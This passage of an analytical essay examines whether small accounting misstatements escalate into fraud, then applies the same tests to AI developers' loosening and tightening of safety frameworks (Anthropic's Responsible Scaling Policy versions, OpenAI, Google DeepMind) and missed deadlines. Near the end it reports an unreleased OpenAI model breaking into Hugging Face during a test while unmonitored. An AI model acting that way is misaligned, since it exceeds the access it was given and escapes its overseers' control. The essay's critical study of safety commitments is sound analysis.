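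Even an attentive auditor can make this mistake. Suppose the furniture maker sells $100,000 of tables every December and never collects $25,000 of that. Its manager starts with the right reserve for bad debts and then lowers it by $4,000 a year.

| Year | Reserve | Change from last year | Amount by which the reserve is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | n/a | $0 |
| 2 | $21,000 | −$4,000 | $4,000 |
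| 3 | $17,000 | −$4,000 | $8,000 |
| 4 | $13,000 | −$4,000 | $12,000 |
| 5 | $9,000 | −$4,000 | $16,000 |

If an auditor asks questions only when a reserve changes by more than $5,000 in a year, a manager can cut it from $25,000 to $9,000 in smaller yearly steps without ever having to explain. The same cut made in one year would prompt questions. A computer following the auditor's rule would also miss the gradual cut, so the fault is in comparing each year's reserve only with the previous year's.

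The auditor could instead compare each reserve with what the shops later failed to pay. In the spring after the second year, the company would have $25,000 of unpaid bills and a reserve of only $21,000. The gap would widen each year, and by the fifth it would be hard to blame on bad luck. This reversal, which also makes managers overstate again, gives auditors information that the experiment's participants never received when judging jars of pennies. Auditors may therefore be better placed than those participants to catch gradual wrongdoing, provided the auditors check how earlier estimates turned out.

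Comparing a figure with last year's is least useful for profit, the figure managers most want to control. In the earlier example of the company that always met its forecasts, an auditor who compared each year's profit with the last would have seen steady growth, while one who examined the balance sheet would have had more to question every year.

Auditors also have a personal reason to accept small changes. An auditor who objects to the reserve in the fifth year may have to explain why they accepted a reserve of $13,000 in the fourth, so they may see the problem by then and still prefer not to raise it.

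### Auditors who knew

Evidence from real audits needs to separate auditors who didn't notice wrongdoing from those who noticed and kept quiet. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that most professionals are in the first group. Accounting firms have a reason to avoid criticising the managers who hire them and pay their fees. Moore and colleagues describe a process they call moral seduction, in which pressure to favour the client builds up so slowly that auditors don't realise how far it has affected their judgement. Bazerman co-wrote the paper, but its argument does not rely on the jar experiments, which were published three years later.

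Moore and colleagues offered some cases to support their theory that observers overlook gradual wrongdoing, but one of the main ones, Waste Management, fits the theory badly. They report that regulators found the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had conspired to hide accurate accounting data from the public. If so, some people at Andersen had noticed the wrongdoing. These people may have found it easier to go along because the amounts had started small, but that would mean they tolerated the wrongdoing rather than overlooked it, and the fees Andersen earned could explain their tolerance equally well.

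False accounting often lasts for years, as it did at the companies in Celentano and colleagues' data that were caught. Auditors had probably approved several sets of false accounts at many of these companies. They may have missed the fraud because it grew gradually. Managers may also have deceived them with forged documents, or the auditors may have been incompetent or afraid of losing the client.

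To isolate the effect of gradual growth, a researcher would need to compare how soon auditors challenged misstatements that reached the same size at different speeds. Changes of audit partner could provide another test. Since 2002, American law has required the partner in charge of an audit to step down after five years. The new partner has not approved the earlier accounts and has less reason to defend them. If auditors miss problems because they have grown used to them, new partners should find more of the long-running ones. However, the new partner usually comes from the same firm, which still wants to keep the client. New partners also know less about the company at first.

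Bazerman's experience with the 2012 paper suggests a simpler explanation, that observers miss wrongdoing because they aren't looking for it. In *Inside an Academic Scandal* (2025), he writes that he had the skills to detect the fabricated data but "simply wasn't on the lookout" before 2021. He had trusted his co-authors, and he doesn't describe getting used to a gradual decline. He now intends to check the data before he publishes anything.

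He also quotes Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who admitted to years of fraud. Stapel recalled that he began by leaving out inconvenient results, then changed single numbers, and eventually invented whole experiments. His account describes a slippery slope, but people close to the case have told Bazerman that the fraud started earlier than Stapel admits. "Nobody ever checked my work," Stapel wrote. "They trusted me." His colleagues never saw the small steps, so they could not have grown used to them.

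Observers who recognise a first wrong act may become more suspicious. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro, in *On the Highway to Hell*, asked people to judge the character of someone who had done something immoral. Participants thought this person was more likely to behave immorally in the future than in the past, and would have a worse character. An auditor who reasoned this way would check a client more closely after finding even a small deliberate misstatement.

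## From small beginnings to prediction

To judge whether an auditor who finds a small misstatement should expect a larger one to follow, we need to know how often companies with small misstatements go on to commit fraud. Studies of fraud cases instead measure how often fraud began with something small.

### Three quarters of the frauds

Take 1,000 imaginary companies. Over several years, 600 of them manage their earnings mildly and 400 don't. Twenty of the 1,000 later commit fraud.

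| Group | Companies | Later frauds | Risk of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed earnings mildly | 600 | 15 | 2.5% |
| Did not | 400 | 5 | 1.25% |
| All companies | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

Three quarters of the frauds began small, but 585 of the 600 companies that managed their earnings mildly never did anything worse. Someone who learns that a company has managed its earnings mildly should raise their estimate of its fraud risk from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. That is twice the risk in the other group, which might justify some extra audit work but is nowhere near enough for an accusation.

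The natural comparison for the three quarters is the 60 percent of all companies that managed their earnings. Even if mild earnings management had nothing to do with fraud, we would expect 12 of the 20 frauds to have begun with it.

The next table keeps the 20 frauds, 15 of which began small, and changes only the number of companies that managed their earnings mildly.

| Companies that managed earnings mildly | Risk of fraud among them | Risk among the rest |
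|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| 600 | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 750 | 2% | 2% |
| 900 | 1.7% | 5% |

In the bottom row, companies that managed their earnings are less likely to commit fraud than those that didn't. Schrand and Zechman's finding that about three quarters of their cases fitted the slippery slope is compatible with any of these rows. To choose between them, we need to know how common small earnings management is among companies that never got into trouble.

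### How common earnings management is

In a late 2011 survey for *Earnings Quality* (2013), Dichev, Graham and colleagues asked finance chiefs what percentage of companies, in any given year, use their discretion within the accounting rules to report earnings that misrepresent how the business performed. The average answer from 169 finance chiefs of public companies was 18.4 percent. They thought a company doing this typically misrepresented about 10 cents of every dollar of earnings per share.

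The researchers asked about other companies because few executives would admit to misrepresenting their own earnings. The answers were therefore informed guesses, and they varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Only 5.4 percent of the people invited responded.

We also can't tell from an annual figure how many companies manage earnings over a longer period. The share that did so at least once in five years would be 18 percent if the same companies did it every year, but 64 percent if every company had an independent 18.4 percent chance each year. The finance chiefs also thought that about two fifths of these companies made profits look lower. If we count only those that inflated profits, the five-year range is roughly 11 to 44 percent. The bottom rows of the table therefore look unlikely, but how much a small beginning raises the risk remains very uncertain.

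### How common fraud is

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected by studying the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them with unusual suspicion. The researchers assumed that these companies had been no more prone to fraud than others, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud they had already begun. If fraud came to light three times as often at Andersen's former clients as at other companies, two thirds of the fraud at those other companies must have stayed hidden.

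They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies and found roughly that ratio. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later surfaced. Dividing that figure by one third gives their main estimate, that 10 percent were committing one (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 14 percent). If the scrutiny missed some fraud at Andersen's former clients, the true figure is higher.

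However, "fraud" here means allegations that companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent. Some of the lawsuits concerned a failure to disclose other offences, such as price-fixing, that are unrelated to accruals. The estimate is only 2.5 percent a year for severe misreporting of the kind auditors can detect, but 41 percent for accounting violations more serious than clerical errors.

Dividing the 10 percent by the finance chiefs' 18 percent doesn't give the risk that mild earnings management leads to fraud. Neither team followed companies from one to the other, so the two groups of companies might overlap almost completely or hardly at all. The estimates also cover different years, and the 10 percent counts frauds in progress, so a fraud that lasts four years appears in four annual totals.

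Even if every severe case was among the 41 percent of companies with accounting violations, about 94 percent of the companies in that group were not misreporting severely in a given year. Some of them may have done so later, which yearly figures can't show.

### The companies that good results rescued

Suppose the managers of the 600 companies that managed their earnings mildly all did so because they expected a better year ahead. At 400 of the companies, earnings improve enough to absorb the reversal. At the other 200, results disappoint. Managers at 185 of these report a bad year, and managers at 15 commit fraud.

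The risk of fraud is 2.5 percent after a small first overstatement of earnings, but 7.5 percent if disappointing results follow. An auditor who waits for the year's results can therefore forecast fraud better than one who considers only the first overstatement.

A researcher who works from enforcement files sees at most the 15 companies. All of them had optimistic managers who turned out to be wrong, so optimism looks disastrous. The researcher doesn't see the 400 companies whose managers were equally optimistic but turned out to be right, because those companies have no enforcement files.

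Schrand and Zechman could not solve this problem with their comparison companies, because they didn't know which of them had made optimistic estimates. Some may have been optimistic and then had a good year. This kind of comparison can show how the two groups differ, but not how often optimism ends in an enforcement action.

Growing misstatements may also be overrepresented in enforcement files, because they are probably easier to spot. Suppose that 20 frauds grow and 20 stay the same size, and that the regulator catches half of the growing ones but only a tenth of the others. A researcher who read its files would find ten growing frauds and two steady ones, and would conclude that five in six frauds grow, when only half do.

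### Following companies forward

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by starting with companies that have had a small lapse and tracking what happens next. *Immaterial Error Corrections and Financial Reporting Reliability* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2021) did this with errors that companies had corrected but considered too small to matter to their earlier accounts. These errors predicted further errors, both small and material, as well as weak internal controls and SEC letters querying the accounts. Choudhary told the Eller College of Management (2021) that small errors were "an equal or better indicator" of potential problems than the material errors that companies correct in restatements.

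This is good evidence that small lapses predict larger ones, but the larger ones were mostly signs of unreliable accounting rather than fraud. A careless accounting department would make small errors one year and large ones another without either causing the other. Some of the errors reported as small may also have been larger than they appeared. Companies have reason to avoid a formal restatement, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (2019) raises the possibility that some disguise a material error as an immaterial one.

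*Prevention is Better than Cure* (2024) presents a more ambitious attempt to spot the slippery slope before misreporting begins. It relies on Benford's law, a pattern in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, in which about 30 percent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. Adjusting figures tends to disturb this pattern, even when the adjustment is justified. The researchers measured how far each company's quarterly accounts departed from the pattern and compared the result with the company's past average. They treated a run of quarters with above-average departures as a sign of a slippery slope.

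Of the companies that misreported, 51 percent had at least three above-average quarters in the year before they first did so, compared with 37 percent of companies with no known misreporting. COBS Insights' *Predicting fraud before it happens* (2026), the researchers' summary of their forecasting work, describes the pattern as "much less pronounced" at companies that don't go on to commit fraud, but using it to predict fraud would still produce many false alarms.

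The full model did better. On cases the researchers had not used to build it, it flagged 91 percent of misreporting companies a year ahead and cleared 70 percent of the others. The published accuracy figures imply that about 16 percent of the companies in this test misreported. The table applies these rates to 1,000 companies.

| | Later misreported | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 144 | 252 | 396 |
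| Not flagged | 15 | 589 | 604 |

A flagged company had a 36 percent chance of misreporting, compared with 2.5 percent for an unflagged one. An auditor could use the model to decide where to look first. But nearly two thirds of the flagged companies had no known misreporting, although some may have misreported undetected.

The model is less informative about the slippery slope itself. About 84 percent of the misreporting companies in the full sample had only restated their accounts, and few of those restatements involved fraud. Each extra quarter in a run raised the estimated risk by only about 2 percent, so a ten-quarter run would raise it by about 22 percent. The model also includes a company's industry and its time in the data, which may explain much of the model's accuracy. Companies that later misreported had more figures in their accounts than the others, and before the researchers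 adjusted for this, their accounts fitted Benford's law better.

Joanne Horton of Warwick Business School draws a bolder conclusion about the path to fraud in Global Finance's *Forecasting Future Fraud*: "It is never a cliff edge but always a slippery slope." The figures don't support "never" or "always", because almost half of the companies that misreported had fewer than three above-average quarters in the year before.

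### Cause, character or pressure

A small lapse may predict a large one because the first caused the second, because a stable disposition produced both, or because outside pressure rose. Suppose managers set a bad-debt reserve slightly too low to meet a demanding forecast, then invent sales three years later because a bank is threatening to call in a loan. If pressure alone caused the fraud, they would have invented the sales even if the reserve had been correct.

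Pressure is a plausible cause. In the survey by Dichev and colleagues, more than 90 percent of finance chiefs agreed that companies misrepresent earnings to influence the share price, and similar majorities cited pressure from outside and inside the company to hit targets. These pressures can all increase over several years.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. Schrand and Zechman's account combines a lasting trait, overconfidence, with the effect of a reversal. Pressure was probably rising too, since profits at the misreporting companies they studied kept falling. The median misreporting company had also issued more shares than its matched counterpart before the misstatements began, which may have given its managers more investors to satisfy.

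A researcher could tell the explanations apart by looking at what happens when only one part of the situation changes. The table shows what each explanation predicts if none of the others applies.

| Explanation | Auditor makes the company correct the first overstatement | A new chief executive takes over the same accounts | Pressure eases, but the old overstatement remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal of the first overstatement | Later fraud becomes less likely | Risk remains | Risk remains |
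| Stable disposition | Risk remains | Later fraud becomes less likely | Risk remains |
| Outside pressure | Risk remains | Risk remains | Later fraud becomes less likely |

Real events are rarely this simple. An auditor who demands a correction also shows the chief executive that someone is checking, which could deter even a habitual rule-breaker. And if the first lapse led to the second by weakening the chief executive's conscience, replacing the chief executive would reduce the risk even though the first lapse was a cause.

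A bigger difficulty is that these changes aren't random, since companies often replace a chief executive because they are in trouble. Larkin, Pierce and colleagues (2021) warn in *The opportunities and challenges of behavioral field research on misconduct* that researchers using existing records have weak evidence about causes unless an outside event changes people's circumstances. Laboratory experimenters can control the circumstances, but they study one influence at a time, while a real executive faces many at once.

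Andersen's collapse helps test whether correcting overstatements prevents later fraud, because it forced about a fifth of large American companies to change auditors for reasons mostly unrelated to their own accounts. If corrections do prevent fraud, former Andersen clients should have committed less of it in the following years. Dyck and colleagues found no significant difference between former Andersen clients and other companies in how often misconduct came to light from 2004 to 2006. This is only weak evidence against the causal explanation, because they were testing whether Andersen's clients were unusually prone to fraud rather than whether corrections prevent it, and they didn't separate companies that had corrected a small overstatement from the rest.

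There is more direct evidence that some people have a lasting disposition to cheat. Larkin and colleagues describe research by Rustagi and Kroell, who found that milk sellers in India who were dishonest in an economic game also added more water to the milk they sold. In another study, people who lied about die rolls for money were more likely to travel on public transport without paying. Lying about a die roll helps to predict a habit of fare dodging, though it can't have caused the habit. But the habit might have made people more willing to lie about the die, so these correlations don't prove that the disposition to cheat came before the habit.

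Character can't explain why fraud becomes more common across the economy and then less common again, because executives as a group don't change enough in a few years. By Dyck and colleagues' count, the share of large companies committing alleged securities fraud that later surfaced rose from 2.9 percent in 1998–1999 to 4.8 percent in 2000–2001, and fell to 2.3 percent by 2004–2005. They cite earlier research in which companies started more frauds during booms, when investors monitored them less and managers had more to gain. Changing circumstances therefore matter, but they need not threaten a company's survival.

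### Four tests for escalation

A series of lapses in a company's accounts or an AI developer's safety record is an escalation only if the acts lie on one scale of severity and become more severe over time. An earlier act must also have made a later one necessary or easier. And escalation must fit the facts better than the rival explanations, which are a stable disposition toward such lapses and rising outside pressure.

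Accounting meets the need for a single scale well, because an investigator can measure both a low reserve and an invented sale by how much each adds to the overstatement on the balance sheet. A count of broken rules would be a worse measure, because it would include a clerk's innocent mistake and could miss a deliberately low reserve. The runs of unusual quarters in *Prevention is Better than Cure* don't meet this need, since they measure how long a company's figures have looked unusual, not how serious the adjustments were.

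There is reasonable evidence that misstatements become more severe over time at companies the SEC has pursued. In Schrand and Zechman's misreporting cases, the median misstatement grew from year to year. They saw no such pattern in the fraud cases, but they had figures for only a handful. Nobody knows how often overstatements in general grow, including those that good results absorbed.

In accounting, managers who overstate earnings and then refuse to report the reversal must overstate again. It is less certain that the first overstatement also makes the next one easier. Psychologists' experiments have produced evidence for and against this, and the main support for the idea that managers learn nobody is checking comes from Cheynel and colleagues' model and data.

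The rival explanations are harder to rule out. An investigator with access to a company's books can compare the effect of reversals with that of current pressure, as in the earlier example of a company that always met its forecasts. But the books can't show whether a different chief executive would have reported a bad year instead.

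## AI developers' framework revisions and missed deadlines

AI developers don't publish anything like a balance sheet, where an outsider could watch an overstatement grow. The closest substitutes are the wording of their safety frameworks, which they have revised many times, and the deadlines they promised to meet.

A revision loosens a framework if it lets the company do something it had promised not to do or makes a duty apply later, and tightens it if it adds a duty or makes an existing one apply sooner. Companies describe some changes as clarifications, but a clearer definition can also change when a duty begins.

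### Anthropic's first four versions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) limited it to catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths. The policy consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model could help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic's models at the time needed ASL-2, and more dangerous ones would need ASL-3 or higher.

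Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, if its safeguards weren't ready. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the old and new versions by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, says the original policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe.

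Anthropic kept the commitment in the next three versions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) all open with the same promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The table lists the main changes Anthropic did make, based on the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

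| Version | Old duty | New duty | Anthropic's reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Repeat full tests after three months | Repeat them after six months | Teams were testing often instead of improving the tests | Loosened |
| 2.0 | Stricter safeguards once a model can copy itself and survive unaided | More testing, and faster preparation of safeguards | These abilities alone don't call for ASL-3 | Loosened |
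| 2.0 | Protect ASL-2 models from rivals who copy them by training on their answers | No such duty | ASL-2 models aren't yet dangerous enough | Loosened |
| 2.0 | No threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | A new threshold | Fast progress could outrun safety testing | Tightened |
| 2.0 | Fewer checks on Anthropic's own assessments | Internal critique and advice from outside experts | Decision makers need a fuller picture | Tightened |
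| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the tests for the next level before building a model at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Capabilities don't come in neat levels | Loosened |
| 2.1 | No threshold for helping state weapons programmes | A new threshold | To show which capabilities need more than ASL-3 | Tightened |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Protect ASL-3 models from theft by all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | Exclude all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state | The main danger is misuse by many users, not theft by a few employees | Loosened |

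Williams and Freund point out another loosening in version 2.0, which isn't in the changelog. Anthropic widened the emergency exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it admitted to four small breaches of version 1.0, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page. It had finished one round of tests three days late. In some tests, it had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It had replaced some of the tasks the policy specified, and it hadn't designed one set of tests to show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of these breaches had created more than a minimal risk.

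Anthropic responded to the late tests by doubling the time allowed, and to the missing safety margin by no longer requiring a specific one. A critic could say it relaxed the rules it had broken. The company's defence is that the extra three days produced better tests, and that nobody yet knows how to calculate the margin reliably. It tightened its practice in one respect, by starting to track tests that left out the basic techniques, and it disclosed all four breaches voluntarily.

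One change in version 2.1 is still in dispute. The original policy required Anthropic to work out how to test for ASL-4 dangers before it had an ASL-3 model. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete about the release of Claude 4 Opus, suggested that the company had abandoned one of its earliest promises. After Anthropic responded, the newsletter added that the company had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from its version history page. On that page, Anthropic mentioned the new duty but not the one it had replaced. Anthropic did disclose the change, but in a place readers could easily miss.

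Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. Anthropic's reasoning may be sound, since a terrorist is more likely to misuse a widely available model than to steal one with an employee's help. But a company about to apply a standard for the first time has an obvious motive to make it easier to meet.

### The end of the pause commitment

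On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The new version separated the safeguards Anthropic would adopt regardless of its competitors from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic put the most demanding safeguards in the second group and wrote that it could not commit to them unilaterally.

| Subject | Duty before version 3.0 | Duty from version 3.0 | Direction |
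|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a dangerous model | Don't train or deploy it, unless the exception applies | Assess the risk in public and explain any decision to go ahead | Loosened |
| Protection from theft by foreign states | Required at the higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry | Loosened |
| AI that could replace an entry-level researcher | Write a case showing that the risks are acceptable | No duty at this level; one higher threshold remains | Loosened |
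| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Required, whatever competitors do | Unchanged |
| Overall risk | No regular overall assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models | Tightened |
| Future safeguards | Later levels promised but mostly undefined | Published goals with dates, which aren't binding | Mixed |
| A competitor's better safeguard | No duty to match it | Make a significant effort to match it, if the cost is similar | Tightened |

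Suppose Anthropic has a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, but hasn't yet protected it against theft by a foreign state. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to stop until the protection was ready, or openly use the exception. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead if it publishes a Risk Report in which it admits the gap and argues that the benefits justify the risk. If the argument depends heavily on competitors' models being just as dangerous, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board.

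Anthropic kept a duty to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building such a model. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safeguards. Otherwise it can choose whether to pause.

Anthropic's main reason for giving up its commitment to pause was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. It argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it dropped the commitment before being forced to pause.

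Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement. Its test results had been ambiguous. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had appeared by the time they finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and a single company could not achieve some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

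According to the same announcement, Anthropic knew in 2023 that the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that by the time it needed them, the world would see the danger and governments would help. The original commitment therefore depended on a political forecast that was too optimistic.

Williams and Freund report another argument for the change, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A similar problem had come up two weeks before the rewrite, on 10 February, when Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and increasingly subjective. Had the model crossed that threshold, the company would have had to show in writing that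 it had reduced the risks from models with unintended goals to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and this requirement. Anthropic had already examined Opus 4.6 in a published report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, but for later models it no longer had to show at this stage that the risk was acceptable.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the old commitments to pause "implied", according to Williams and Freund. That is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier description of an explicit commitment to pause. But the exception had been broad since October 2024, and Anthropic could probably have used it if a rival with weaker safeguards had been about to overtake it. In practice, the default changed. Anthropic used to have to justify continuing as an exception to its own rule, and now it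 has to justify continuing in a routine report.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, since no other leading developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to go ahead. But they worried that the company would be "grading its own homework", and that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

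A harsher critic, thezvi, concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". This goes a little too far, because Anthropic must still maintain its ASL-3 protections and delay in the two situations described above. But thezvi is right that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one.

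### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months.

| Version | Old duty | New duty | Anthropic's reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2026 | Research threshold applies when a model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Applies when AI could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of progress | Readers could take the old wording in two ways | Mostly clarified |
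| 3.2, April 2026 | Company decides whether to seek an optional outside review | The Trust can demand one and must approve the reviewers | None given | Tightened |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Extra protection when AI significantly helps expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extra protection when AI can stand in for rare specialists in making weapons at least as deadly as COVID-19 | To match the threat better | Mixed |
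| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold compares progress with what it would have been without AI | Progress must also be double the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | A steady overall pace isn't a sign of runaway progress | Loosened |
| 3.4 | Show full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version to the rest | Some details are highly sensitive, and the company is growing | Loosened |
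| 3.4 | Risk Reports describe the position at publication | They may describe the position up to 30 days earlier | Last-minute changes made it harder to be thorough | Loosened |
| 3.4 | No duty to reveal where the public version has cuts | Disclose each cut in general terms | The previous report had already done so | Tightened |

In version 3.3, Anthropic changed the biological threshold by lowering the amount of harm a weapon must be able to cause but raising the amount of help a model must be able to give. A model that was useful to an expert team but couldn't replace a leading specialist might have crossed the old threshold and not the new one.

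For the research threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defined doubling the pace of progress as fitting two years of normal progress into one. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Suppose chips become scarce, so that the improvement would be only fourfold without AI's help. Under version 3.1, a 16-fold improvement (4 × 4) would then have been enough to cross the threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must also compare the improvement with the earlier ninefold pace, so crossing the threshold still takes an 81-fold improvement.

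Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the new definition. The threshold is meant to catch runaway progress, and progress may stay steady if AI tools are only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. But the new definition is harder to meet. Once a model meets it, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers the model, and its two remaining duties to delay can apply.

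If Anthropic had hoped to put these duties off, it gained little time. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold.

Some outside evidence suggests that a warning was due earlier. METR's evaluators had access to private company data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

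Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December. Two days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies substantially revised their frameworks in 2025.

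| Date | Company | Change | Company's reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended a level of security for each dangerous capability | To put the strongest protection where the risk is greatest | Tightened |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Made some safeguards depend on whether other developers adopt them | Safeguards do less good if only one developer has them | Loosened |
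| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking models' ability to persuade people | It would handle persuasion through other policies | Loosened |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Rivals' releases could change the overall level of risk | Loosened |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Added reports on safeguards to its reports on capabilities | To show whether the safeguards are sufficient | Tightened |
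| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale | Such models could cause severe harm | Tightened |

OpenAI attached conditions to its new exception. The company would have to announce that it was using the exception, judge that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

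With this change, all three companies had made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors did. Anthropic had widened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind followed in February 2025 and OpenAI in April. Williams and Freund feared that others would copy Anthropic's change of February 2026, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already adopted this kind of condition. The companies differed more on manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion a few months before Google DeepMind added a threshold for a similar danger.

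In August 2026, OpenAI announced a more thorough rewrite. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought the existing framework, most of it from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI decided on the rewrite because it had found that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks, and because another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that broke in because it had underestimated what the model could do.

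OpenAI tightened its monitoring at once by checking everything its most capable models generate during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. The checks added about 20 percent to the computing power required. OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. These measures delayed its work and cost it money, so they are better evidence of tightening than a new promise would be. The rewrite of the thresholds could be either tightening or loosening, because OpenAI began it just as one of its models was approaching a limit.

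### Deadlines across the industry

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Williams and Freund counted 12 developers, including Anthropic, that had a framework like Anthropic's by March 2026. By that count, at least four of the 16 companies still had no such framework more than a year after the deadline.

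xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published only a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. That made it due on 10 May. The company published it on 20 August, 102 days late.

Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, which summarises a model's testing and limitations, on 16 April. Critics considered this a 22-day delay because Google had promised to publish such information about important new models. Google said an experimental release didn't need a card yet. Since Google had not promised a particular date, this is a disputed delay rather than a missed deadline like xAI's.

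Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It published the first with version 3.0 in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, close to the six-month limit.

### Anthropic's Roadmap goals

The most detailed record of promised dates comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals the company introduced with version 3.0. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic publishes its progress and has promised to try not to weaken them just because it can't meet them. The table uses Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the goals it has completed, changed or withdrawn.

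| Goal | Promised date | What happened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March | 3 days early |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April | At most 1 day late |
| Decide whether to set a new goal on customers' data | 11 May 2026 | Decided against it on 5 May | 6 days early |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete 8 July | At most 7 days late |
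| Study the cost of extreme security measures | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | Mostly done by 30 September | 138 days after the first date, on time for the second |
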